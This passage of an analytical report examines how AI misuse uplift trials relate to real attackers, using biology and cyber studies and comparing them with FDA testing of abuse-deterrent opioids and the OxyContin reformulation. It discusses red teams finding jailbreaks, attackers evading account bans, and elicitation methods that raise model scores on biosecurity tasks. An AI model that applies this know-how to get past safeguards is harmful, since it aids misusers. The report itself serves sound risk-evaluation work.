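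Ethics boards, which review most research on people, would not allow a realistic punishment. American federal rules require researchers to minimise risks to participants, and normally to explain those risks and let people leave without penalty. Researchers could try to convince participants they might be prosecuted, but that would cause real distress and undermine their consent.

A study also can't legally ask volunteers to use stolen identities or buy illegal goods. Researchers can keep an unusual purchase legal by first getting permission from the police and suppliers, but the participants then don't face the risk that the study was meant to recreate.

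Honeypots partly avoid this difficulty because the intruders choose to commit the crime and the researchers own the computers. The researchers still have to protect other people, so on the Chinese network, intruders could use a honeypot for 30 days but a firewall prevented them from harming other devices. Nobody could safely run the equivalent experiment in biology, because it would mean letting a real attacker work on a weapon to see whether anyone reported them to the police.

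Some strategies are illegal to test, so evaluators rely on expert judgement for them, as Clymer and colleagues do for account bans in their safety case. A developer has to adjust for bans only once for a given set of identity checks, and existing studies may already contain the information needed.

The hypothetical developer in the safety case also reports the most serious cases to the authorities after a human review. Its identity checks are meant to make banned users more likely to attract suspicion if they open new accounts. But the risk calculation counts only time, so a report that leads to an arrest counts for no more than the time it takes to replace an account. The calculation therefore overstates the danger if reports stop attackers. It understates the danger if a chatbot replaces steps that risk detection, because the attacker is then more likely to go unnoticed as well as finish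 sooner.

Experts have little evidence for estimating the chance of discovery, because police records include only the plots that somebody noticed. Small disagreements about the risk per step also have large effects. If an attack has 50 steps that each risk discovery, 61% of attackers go unnoticed when the risk per step is 1%, 36% when it is 2%, and 13% when it is 4%. AI that replaces 20 of those steps multiplies the chance of going unnoticed by 1.2 if the risk per step is 1%, and by 2.3 if it is 4%.

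Evaluators can show how their uplift estimate changes across such a range instead of choosing one value. They can also get better evidence about the number of exposed steps by recording how many orders and outside questions people in each arm of a trial would have needed to finish the task.

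## When a trial result is a lower bound

Trial participants differ from attackers in ways that can make a result too high or too low. People who worry about misuse still often treat the result as a lower bound, assuming that attackers would gain at least as much from AI as the participants did. They reason that attackers badly want to succeed, whereas participants work for a wage and go home when the session ends.

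If a trial result were a lower bound for attackers, a developer could act on a worrying result without first finding out how attackers differ from volunteers. But attackers may succeed at least as often as volunteers while getting less help from AI.

### Success, uplift and overall risk

Suppose 10% of trial participants succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it. Attackers work harder, and 40% of them would succeed without AI and 45% with it.

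| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Harder-working attackers | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

The volunteers' 25% success rate with AI is a correct lower bound for attackers, who succeed 45% of the time with AI. But the uplift measured in the trial is not a lower bound on attackers' uplift, which is only a third as large. Attackers could do most of what AI did for the volunteers by working harder.

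If 100 such attackers have AI, 45 succeed, and a government preparing for attacks has to plan for all 45. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know that 5 of those 45 would have failed without it.

Overall risk is a third quantity, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much harm each success does, and it can change much less than uplift. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. The difference could arise if people like the participants were responsible for a quarter of the total risk, because multiplying their share by five would double the total (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). The forecasters may have had other reasons, such as doubts about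 how much laboratory skill limits attackers.

### What the argument assumes

For a trial to give a lower bound on attackers' success with AI, four things must be true:

- Attackers try at least as hard as the participants.
- Attackers are at least as able, with at least as much money and equipment.
- Extra effort and ability don't reduce the chance of success.
- The participants had no help that attackers lack.

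A lower bound on uplift needs all of these and one more: uplift must rise when success does.

Attackers may try harder than trial participants because they have more at stake and because some trials asked little of people. Some participants earned a flat hourly wage, and Active Site forbade study at home. But Active Site's participants attended almost every session for eight weeks, and few people working alone without pay would keep that up. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, expect most such studies to use college students, who are probably already highly motivated and used to AI.

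The assumption about effort is therefore safest for the most determined attackers and doubtful for the average one. That may be enough when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. But for a common crime such as fraud, where the total number of successes matters, an analyst can't multiply the success rate of the most determined criminals by the number of all criminals.

Attackers' abilities vary just as widely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can act on information from AI. According to the same review, lone attackers are likely to gain mainly information and help with problems, while their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back.

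Trial participants may be more capable than many of these lone attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that practical constraints can lead organisations to test their own employees or only people with a security clearance. Employees of an AI company may have better technical skills than many attackers, and people with a clearance may know more about the subject. Even among the "novices" in Active Site's trial, half came from biological sciences and another third from other scientific or technical fields, according to Hong and colleagues. A trial of such people could give a lower bound for an organised group and an overestimate for someone working alone.

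### When more work makes things worse

Extra effort may make results worse if people don't notice when they are going wrong. If they did notice, they could simply do less whenever less work gave better results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants with AI improved over time on most sets of problems, but their scores fell slightly over time on the 13-hour task. Participants were also far too confident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI averaged only about 45%, compared with 35% for those without AI. An attacker who spent months acting on an answer they felt certain of would often waste the effort.

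Attackers with more money or skill may also choose a more ambitious plan or take more steps that expose them to the police, which could make them less likely to succeed than a less ambitious attacker. For a fixed task, though, these look like exceptions, and the desk-based study's results mostly support the assumption that people with AI do better when they spend longer on it.

### Help that attackers don't have

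Participants often get help that makes a trial easier than an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the stages as separate tasks, and simplified some of them, particularly DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project on their own.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran a pilot study with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help that an attacker can't count on, for example with wording another question to the chatbot.

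In the example of the harder-working attackers, suppose only 30% can set up a laboratory, and these people are no better or worse than the rest at the work itself. With AI, 45% × 30% = 13.5% of attackers succeed. That is less than the trial's 25%, so the trial no longer gives a lower bound even on the success rate. Without AI, 12% succeed, so uplift is 1.5 percentage points. If AI also helped people set up laboratories and raised the share who can do so from 30% to 50%, then 22.5% would succeed with AI and uplift would be 10.5 points.

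Trials also deny participants help that attackers may have, such as advice from friends or answers from internet forums. But this help doesn't reliably make up for lacking something the trial supplied. If a trial supplied a laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by claiming only that attackers *who already have a laboratory* would succeed at least as often as the participants.

A similar limit applies when the outcome is a written plan. In the Amazon study, 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans, and 67 experts assessed them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a gap between what people can plan and what they can do, and researchers can't close it by letting participants carry out their plans. A good score in such a study could at most be a lower bound on attackers' ability to write plans.

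### Why uplift can shrink as success grows

Attackers' uplift is related to the trial's by a simple sum:

attacker uplift = trial uplift + extra success with AI − extra success without AI

"Extra" means how much better attackers do than participants in the same situation. In the opening example, participants' uplift is 15 percentage points. Attackers do 20 points better than participants when both have AI and 30 points better when neither does, so attackers' uplift is 15 + 20 − 30 = 5 points. The trial result is a lower bound on attackers' uplift only if their advantages help them at least as much with AI as without it.

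The attackers' success rate without AI also limits how much AI can add. If they would succeed 90% of the time without it, AI can add at most 10 percentage points, whatever a trial of beginners found. The next table shows what would happen if AI tripled everyone's odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, a rise from 10% to 25% triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3.

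| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |

On this assumption, the trial's 15 points would be a lower bound on the gain for attackers who succeed 10% to 75% of the time without AI. Attackers outside that range would gain less than the participants did. So a trial is more likely to understate the uplift for more skilled people if almost all its participants fail than if many succeed.

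The harder-working attackers in the opening example started at 40% and gained only 5 points, so the ceiling can't explain their small gain. AI must have been less useful to them, multiplying their odds by only 1.2. This is plausible when AI supplies something that hard work would also supply, such as the right scientific paper. If AI makes hard work more productive, for instance by explaining why an experiment failed, attackers could gain more than the volunteers.

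The evidence from real studies is mixed. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Persistence helped both groups, but the difference between them fell from 40 percentage points to 20. With five people in each group, one person accounts for 20 points, so this illustrates how uplift can shrink but is very weak evidence that it usually does. RAND's cyber trial, in which novices gained more than technical participants, fits the same pattern, but that difference was also uncertain.

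In the desk-based biology study, however, extra time increased uplift, because most participants with AI improved over time and those without it hardly did. An attacker with weeks to spend on such problems might gain more from AI than the participants did, at least until the improvement levelled off.

Results from a hacking contest called NeuroGrid seem to support both views. Teams had 72 hours to attempt up to 36 challenges, some with human-supervised AI agents and others without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams and shrank toward the top of the ranking. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*,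 reports that AI raised elite teams' output by up to 4.1 times.

The contest can't answer this question. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the 120 AI teams in the analysis may have differed from the 958 human-only teams in other ways. The two reports also use different measures, and if a measure has a maximum, the best teams have little room to raise their scores.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states may get little relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. In the opening example, AI multiplies attackers' success by only 1.125. If each attacker's success did ten times as much harm as a novice's, 5 extra successes among attackers would do more damage than 15 among novices.

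### Getting too little out of the model

The best argument for treating uplift as a lower bound is that participants don't get everything they could from AI, which researchers call under-elicitation. In the desk-based study, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so a better user could have gained more from them.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. Better elicitation methods include writing more careful instructions, giving the model software tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would.

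Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much repeated attempts can matter. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. On one set of biosecurity tasks it scored 28% on average, but 52% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each task. However, a user only benefits from this if they can recognise the best attempt, which a novice often can't do.

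Unlike most of an attacker's other advantages, skill with AI helps only people who have AI. In the trial where 10% of the control group succeeded, if better use of the model raised the AI group's success rate from 25% to 35%, uplift would rise from 15 percentage points to 25. Under-elicitation therefore makes a trial understate both success and uplift. If participants lack time or general skill, the trial may understate success but overstate uplift.

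Attackers won't necessarily be better at elicitation than trial participants. UK AISI says attackers vary widely in technical skill, in the expertise needed to judge a model's answers, and in access to computing power. Some would use AI less well than participants who had taken Active Site's four-hour course. Under-elicitation is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a trial shows the most a skilled attacker could gain, but a weaker reason to think the average attacker would gain more than the participants did.

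*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applies similar reasoning to automated tests of a model. It treats scores on these tests as typically lower bounds on the model's capability, because a motivated user could probably get more from the model. But a model scores too high if the answers were in its training data, and nobody knows exactly how a score translates into success in a real laboratory.

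### An estimate is not a bound

Even if every assumption held, the lower bound would have to be set below the percentage observed in a trial. The assumptions concern the true success rate among people like the participants, and a trial only estimates that rate. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as about 1.8%, so the trial can't support a higher minimum than that. For uplift, a rough 95% interval runs from −9 to 6 percentage points, and −9 is useless as a minimum because it allows for AI making attackers much less successful.

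When nobody succeeds in a small trial, the true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose none of 77 people had completed the tasks. If each had a true chance p of success, the probability of no successes would be (1 − p)^77. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.8%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3.8%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of people, gives 3.9%. At that rate, about 39 of 1,000 similar people would succeed.

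This 3.9% is an *upper* bound only for people like those tested, under the same conditions, so it doesn't limit how often attackers succeed. Someone who argues that attackers do at least as well as volunteers can't also treat a low success rate for volunteers as the maximum for attackers. A null result therefore becomes less reassuring as the case that the trial gives a lower bound gets stronger.

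As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest giving AI to at least 100 trial participants if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that researchers can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if each participant has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that all 100 will fail. Researchers would need 299 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. They would also need to test persistence separately, because 100 people who each try once don't learn from failure as one person trying 100 times would.

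Reflection AI ran a much smaller study before releasing Beam. Twenty people with no scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI called the evidence uncertain but concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novice attackers.

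The study had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure what either model added compared with the internet. For example, it can't show whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well without AI. The missing control group would matter less if almost nobody could succeed with AI, because AI can't add more successes than the total. But ten people per model are far too few to show that. If none of ten people write a good plan, up to 26% of similar people might still be able to, at 95% confidence.

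Comparing Beam with Kimi, a model that anyone could already download, is a reasonable way to test what releasing Beam would add. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, which Reflection AI reads as slight evidence that Beam is safer. But almost all of that difference comes from one person in the Kimi group who scored 56, without whom Kimi's mean would be about 1.1.

### The case that trials overstate risk

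Several people who run or study these trials think the results could be too low. Hong and colleagues say that theirs may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because people will probably become better at using AI. SecureBio warns that readers may take a null result to mean there is no risk, when they should conclude that the trial's design can't detect it. It adds that wrongly ruling out a biological danger would be far worse than a false alarm. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular result is too low or too high.

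There is also good evidence that trials can overstate how much AI helps attackers. Participants may be more skilled than many attackers, they often have free materials, expert help or models without safeguards, and they don't need to hide. For cyber trials, Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also strengthen defenders, which tests of offence alone don't measure. A model could therefore greatly improve attackers' scores in an exercise while successful attacks in the real world rose much less, or fell.

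Luca Righetti, who wrote METR's February 2026 account of the Active Site trial, leaves open whether such trials' estimates are too low or too high. Righetti says more about why they might be too low, noting that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI and that other companies may need months to build useful tools around a new model. But Righetti also thinks the trial suggests the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from the models' test scores.

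These views are easier to reconcile if we separate success in a trial from success in an attack. A trial can underestimate how much AI helps someone who has a laboratory, while overestimating how many people could get one and finish the work without being caught. Nobody has measured both errors for the same kind of attack, so we have no general reason to think that one outweighs the other.

### Which conclusions survive

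*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating exactly which people, tasks, period, setting and AI system a result applies to. With those limits stated, trials can still support some conclusions about attackers.

Knowing which step people fail at, often called the bottleneck, can be more useful than knowing the overall success rate. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks because a little uplift there could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose letting participants attempt each step even if they failed an earlier one. Otherwise, few people reach the later steps, and researchers don't learn how hard those steps are.

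A bottleneck can change when models improve. In Active Site's trial, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly, but Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools built for biology make fewer such errors. SecureBio suggests matching the mistakes in a trial to questions in automated tests, then using those questions to check whether a new model makes the same mistakes. These tests are much cheaper than a new trial, but they can't reveal a bottleneck that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials.

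Null results also go out of date, as RAND's did when AI agents solved the cyber challenges within months of the trial. METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Righetti notes that this assumption fails for irreversible releases, including open-weight models such as Beam.

| Conclusion drawn from a trial | Does it hold for attackers? | Condition |
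|---|---|---|
| A success shows that the task is possible | Yes | The attacker has the same tools, materials and help. A good written plan shows only that planning is possible. |
| A null result shows that AI gives little help | Only in part | The trial was large enough to detect an effect that matters, and the task was neither too easy nor too hard for the control group. The result covers only similar people and the models tested. |
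| Attackers' uplift is at least as large as the trial's | Sometimes | Attackers' advantages help them at least as much with AI as without it, and the claim uses the low end of the confidence interval. |
| The step where participants failed is the bottleneck | Often | Attackers face the same steps with similar help, and newer models haven't removed the difficulty. |
| One model helps attackers more than another | Sometimes | The difference doesn't depend on a few participants, and attackers would use the models in similar ways with similar safeguards. |
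| There is no risk | No | A trial can't establish this, because it leaves out other attackers, other routes, later models and the number of attempts. |

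## How drug regulators test products against tampering

Drug regulators have long dealt with products that some users try to tamper with. Opioids such as oxycodone relieve severe pain, but some people take them to get high. Many opioid tablets release their dose over about 12 hours, and someone who breaks the slow-release mechanism gets the whole dose at once. Drug companies have therefore developed abuse-deterrent versions, which are harder to tamper with or less rewarding to take after tampering.

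The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge abuse-deterrent opioids before they go on sale. Ordinary clinical trials are little help because patients in them take the tablets as directed, so the FDA asks manufacturers for four other categories of evidence in its guidance document *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015). The guidance defines abuse as deliberate non-medical use for a psychological or physical effect, and warns that "abuse-deterrent" doesn't mean abuse-proof. At the time, no technology had proved able to deter the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets.

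### Four categories of evidence

Category 1 testing takes place in a laboratory, where chemists try to defeat the product's protections against tampering. They start with simple methods, move on to more sophisticated ones, and record how much effort each takes. FDA suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would tamper with the product. The chemists can stop once they succeed, so the result measures how hard the protections are to defeat, much like the evasion cost in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues.

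Category 2 tests measure pharmacokinetics, which is how much of a drug reaches the blood and how fast. Speed matters because drugs that act faster generally have a higher potential for abuse. Staff tamper with the product using the method that released the most drug in the laboratory, and volunteers then take it. *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation* (Webster, Pantaleon and colleagues, 2018) compared a deterrent morphine tablet with an ordinary slow-release one after both had been tampered with. The peak level in the blood was 49% lower with the deterrent tablet, and exposure in the first half hour was 75% lower.

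Category 3 consists of human abuse potential studies, in which experienced recreational users take the product and rate how much they like it. In Category 4 studies, researchers check whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths have fallen in the community since the product went on sale. The FDA requires Category 4 studies for every opioid whose label claims abuse-deterrent properties. These studies need comparison products because abuse may fall for other reasons, such as a police crackdown.

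The guidance also covers how users may adapt to deterrents. A product that deters snorting but not injection may lead people to inject, which spreads infectious diseases. According to Webster and colleagues, this happened with Opana ER, an opioid with supposed deterrent properties, and the manufacturer withdrew it at FDA's request. FDA also expects that people may eventually learn to defeat a technology that once worked, in which case the agency may require a new label.

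### A human abuse potential study, step by step

*The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017) has no meaningful abuse potential* (Shram, Henningfield and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical category 3 study. Esmethadone is an experimental antidepressant, not an abuse-deterrent opioid, but it is chemically related to the opioid methadone, so the researchers tested whether people would enjoy it the way they enjoy oxycodone.

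They first recruited healthy adults who had used opioids recreationally at least ten times, including at least once in the previous 12 weeks. They excluded anyone with a history of drug or alcohol dependence.

Volunteers then went through a qualification phase. Each took oxycodone on one occasion and a placebo on another, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated how much they liked each one on a scale from 0 (strong disliking) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strong liking). To continue, they had to tolerate the oxycodone, rate it at least 65 and at least 15 points above the placebo, and rate the placebo between 40 and 60.

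Fifty people entered the main phase, and 47 completed all five treatments, which were oxycodone, a placebo and three different doses of esmethadone. Participants took the treatments in random order, at least 11 days apart. They swallowed the same number of tablets and capsules each time, so neither they nor the staff could tell the treatments apart by appearance. They repeatedly rated how much they liked each treatment over two days, and the researchers used each person's highest rating.

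| Treatment | Mean highest liking | Median highest liking |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone | 83.2 | 85 |
| Esmethadone, six times the proposed daily dose | 64.9 | 58 |
| Esmethadone, three times the proposed daily dose | 58.7 | 50 |
| Esmethadone, proposed daily dose | 54.2 | 50 |
| Placebo | 52.7 | 50 |

The study compared oxycodone with placebo to check that its scores could identify a drug that people are known to abuse. If participants hadn't preferred oxycodone, a low score for esmethadone wouldn't have been evidence that it has little potential for abuse.

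Shram and colleagues decided in advance to count esmethadone as equivalent to placebo if the difference was less than 11 points, and they concluded that it was equivalent at every dose. At the highest dose, the median difference was 7 points, but the difference between the means was 12.2. The researchers tested the median because the differences were skewed, but the median barely reflects the responses of the people who liked the drug most. About a quarter of participants liked the highest dose at least 23 points more than the placebo. Oxycodone still scored much higher, so the study is good evidence that esmethadone is less attractive than oxycodone to most users, but weaker evidence that hardly anyone would abuse it.

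FDA's own tests for abuse-deterrent opioids also focus on typical users. The main one compares the average liking for the ordinary drug, C, with the average for the deterrent product, T, after tampering with both. The product passes if the data show that

C − T > δ × (C − 50)

where the company chooses the fraction δ before the study. If the ordinary drug scores 85 and δ is 0.3, liking must fall by more than 10.5 points. A secondary test can check whether most participants' liking fell by at least that fraction. Suppose 70 of 100 participants drop from 85 to a neutral 50 and the other 30 still give 85. The average falls by 24.5 points, so the product passes both tests, although 30% of participants like it as much as ever. As with attackers, those 30 may account for most of the later harm.

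### What the qualification phase does to the result

The qualification phase makes a small study more sensitive by screening out volunteers who can't feel the drug's effects. Suppose a third of volunteers can't feel them and rate everything at 50, while the rest like one product 30 points more than another. Without screening, the average difference would be 20 points, and researchers would need more volunteers to detect it.

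This phase can remove most of the volunteers. In a study of the sleeping pill lemborexant, 107 people failed to qualify, while 39 went on to take the study drugs (Moline, Asakura and colleagues, 2023, *The abuse potential of lemborexant, a dual orexin receptor antagonist*). Forty-two of the 107 couldn't distinguish one or both of the comparison drugs, zolpidem and suvorexant, from placebo. In Webster and colleagues' study, 27 of 48 people passed the equivalent test.

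The remaining participants are unusually responsive, so their ratings help to show whether one product is more attractive than another, but not how many people in the general population would abuse it. In the main phase, participants liked lemborexant more than placebo at every dose, and about as much as the two comparison drugs. Moline and colleagues argue that such studies are more likely to overstate real abuse than to understate it. Suvorexant, which works in the same way as lemborexant, also scored about as high as zolpidem in an earlier study. But researchers who looked at what recreational users wrote online about suvorexant found no pattern of people taking it to get high.

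Lemborexant's maker employed some of the review's authors and would benefit from looser legal controls on the drug. Online posts are also weak evidence, since many people who abuse a drug never write about it. But other drugs fit the same pattern. The opioid tapentadol scored well on some measures of abuse potential, yet people abused it less often than other prescription opioids. (Part of the reason may be that doctors prescribed it less.)

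*Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse* (Raffa, Pergolizzi and colleagues, 2012) points out that nobody knows how much abuse would fall if people's liking for a drug fell by, say, 20%. It describes a small experiment with nine people who abused opioids and nine who didn't. Both groups reported similar effects from oxycodone, but only the people who abused opioids chose to take it when they weren't in pain. So similar feelings can lead to different behaviour. FDA's 2015 guidance lists the link between trial scores and abuse in the community as a question that still needs research.

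Even experienced users are only proxies for the people who misuse these drugs. Raffa and colleagues note that studies rarely include people with serious mental illness, chronic pain or another addiction. Some of these exclusions are ethically justified, because giving opioids to someone in treatment for addiction could cause a relapse.

### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

The best test of whether this kind of evidence predicts real behaviour came in August 2010. Purdue Pharma stopped shipping its slow-release oxycodone tablet, OxyContin, and within days began shipping a version harder to crush or dissolve, at the same price. The FDA's guidance came five years later, but the new tablet relied on the same idea of making tampering difficult.

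The new version worked in the sense that self-reported non-medical use of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the new tablet caused the rise in heroin deaths, because governments were also restricting opioids in other ways. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states and found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin abuse had been most common, as expected if the tablet pushed people towards heroin. Heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin abuse before 2010, and the difference appeared the year after the tablet changed. Abuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, and leaving out Florida, which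 had closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, did not change the result.

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new version may explain as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths, because changes in heroin deaths and other opioid deaths largely cancelled out.

Evans, Lieber and Power reached the same conclusion with monthly data in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018). A statistical test for sudden changes in trend identified September 2010, the month after the switch, as the most likely turning point for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a downward turn at that time, which makes a general crackdown a less likely explanation. Heroin deaths also grew fastest in states where both heroin and oxycodone had been most widely used. They found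 that every opioid death the new tablet prevented was offset by a heroin death.

Total deaths can stay the same even if many people stop taking drugs. Suppose 1,000 people abuse a tablet that kills 1% of them a year, so 10 die. When a new version is introduced, 400 of them stop using the tablet. Of those, 200 give up drugs and 200 switch to heroin, which kills 2% a year. Six of the remaining 600 tablet users and 4 of the 200 heroin users die, so there are still 10 deaths. In practice, fewer people may have given up drugs than in this example. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs altogether.

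Some researchers doubt that the new tablet was the main cause of the rise in heroin deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022) describes the findings as mixed and cites research that found people had begun switching to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but they argue that an earlier trend can't explain such a sharp acceleration in 2010. The state comparisons and the monthly timing support their argument. The 80% figure is less certain, because it is extrapolated to the whole country from differences between states.

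### Ten years later

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017. States with more OxyContin abuse before 2010 later had larger increases in total overdose rates and in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. This was the opposite of what researchers had hoped, which was that the new tablet would eventually save lives by reducing the number of people who became addicted. Powell and Pacula think that the many new customers helped illegal drug markets grow and change. The cause is harder to establish over a longer period, because other differences between states have more time to affect the results. But a study that stopped in 2013 would have found no change in total deaths and missed a possible increase.

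FDA's advisers reviewed Purdue's four required studies in September 2020. According to The Hospitalist (2020), most of the advisers concluded that the new version of OxyContin had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection of the drug, but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses. Purdue noted that overdoses had fallen among patients with prescriptions for OxyContin alone. FDA staff replied that few people used OxyContin without other opioids, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020).

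Tampering tests can correctly predict that people will abuse a product less in the ways it resists, but they don't show whether total harm will fall. Webster and colleagues say that clinical studies of deterrent opioids appear to have predicted real reductions in abuse, and cite falls of 30% to 85% for OxyContin. Those figures cover only OxyContin, whereas the studies of heroin measure what people used instead.

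### Who still tampers with a harder product

Xtampza ER, a deterrent form of oxycodone, went on sale in 2016. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* (Severtson, Kreider and colleagues, 2020) found that American poison centres recorded only 10 cases of its abuse or misuse in the first three years. Per prescription, ordinary fast-acting oxycodone had 2.3 times as many cases, and other slow-release deterrent opioids had 5.2 times as many.

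In 2021 and 2022, Burkett, Dart and Black surveyed 628 adults who had used at least one of several opioids in a way their doctor hadn't directed (*Motivations, perceived risk, and tampering of XTAMPZA ER and abuse-deterrent opioid drugs*, 2025). The maker of Xtampza ER paid for the survey but did not take part in the analysis.

| Product | Non-medical users | Number who tampered | Share of all 628 | Share of the product's non-medical users |
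|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xtampza ER | 56 | 23 | 4% | 41% |
| Other slow-release deterrent opioids | 256 | 81 | 13% | 32% |
| Ordinary slow-release opioids | 459 | 103 | 16% | 22% |
| Fast-acting oxycodone | 225 | 67 | 11% | 30% |

Xtampza ER looks best when rates are calculated across everyone in the survey and worst when they are calculated only among people who used the product. The first rate is low mainly because few people used it. The second may be high because its users had more serious drug problems. Of these users, 36% scored in the moderate-to-severe range on a standard screening questionnaire, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Doctors may prescribe deterrent opioids to patients they are already worried about, and a product that is hard to abuse may deter all but the most determined users.

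The 41% is also imprecise because it comes from only 56 users. Some of the tampering was probably harmless. Seventeen of the 23 people said they did it partly to make the medicine easier to swallow, though 19 said they wanted a stronger high. Burkett and colleagues think most of the 23 used methods that probably left the slow-release mechanism intact.

An AI developer could see the same pattern after strengthening its safeguards. If casual misusers leave, a larger share of those who remain will be trying to get past the safeguards, even if the total number of attempts has fallen. The developer would need to know both the share and the total, and ideally where the casual misusers went.

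### What AI misuse studies can borrow

Some of FDA's methods would work for AI with little change, such as recruiting people who resemble misusers and having experts defeat the product's safeguards before participants receive it. A developer could have a red team look for jailbreaks first, as in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, and then give trial participants the model along with whatever jailbreaks the team found. The trial would show how much the model helps once its safeguards have failed.

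Uplift trials could also add a third group with a human tutor, which would play the same role as the oxycodone arm of the esmethadone study. This group would help interpret results like those of Active Site's trial, where few people finished in either arm. If the tutored novices also failed, the result would be weak evidence about AI's effect.

Other features of these drug studies don't transfer to AI trials. Participants in a human abuse potential study take a product that someone else has prepared and say how they feel. They don't look for a better method, switch to another drug or try again next week. Experts do the tampering and users judge the result, whereas an attacker who uses AI has to do both and then carry out the advice. How much participants like the product isn't a useful outcome for an AI trial either, since an attacker cares about success. A drug also wears off within days,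 so each person can try several treatments in turn. An AI trial can't easily do this, because people remember what they learn from a chatbot.

Measurement after release is as important for AI as for opioids, but it may be harder. The OxyContin studies could detect substitution because American death records cover every drug and thousands of people died each year. An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. If it bans 1,000 accounts and their owners move to a competitor, the ban looks like a success in its records. Researchers could detect such a shift in fraud or ordinary hacking by combining data from several companies with crime reports. They could also track prices, since FDA accepts a drug's street price as supporting evidence. If a safeguard made misuse harder, stolen accounts and working jailbreaks for that model should become more expensive. If the price of access to other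 models rose at the same time, that would suggest attackers were switching. Biological attacks are so rare that there would be too few cases to count, and developers can't wait ten years to learn whether a safeguard worked.

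## Trial designs that let participants act as attackers

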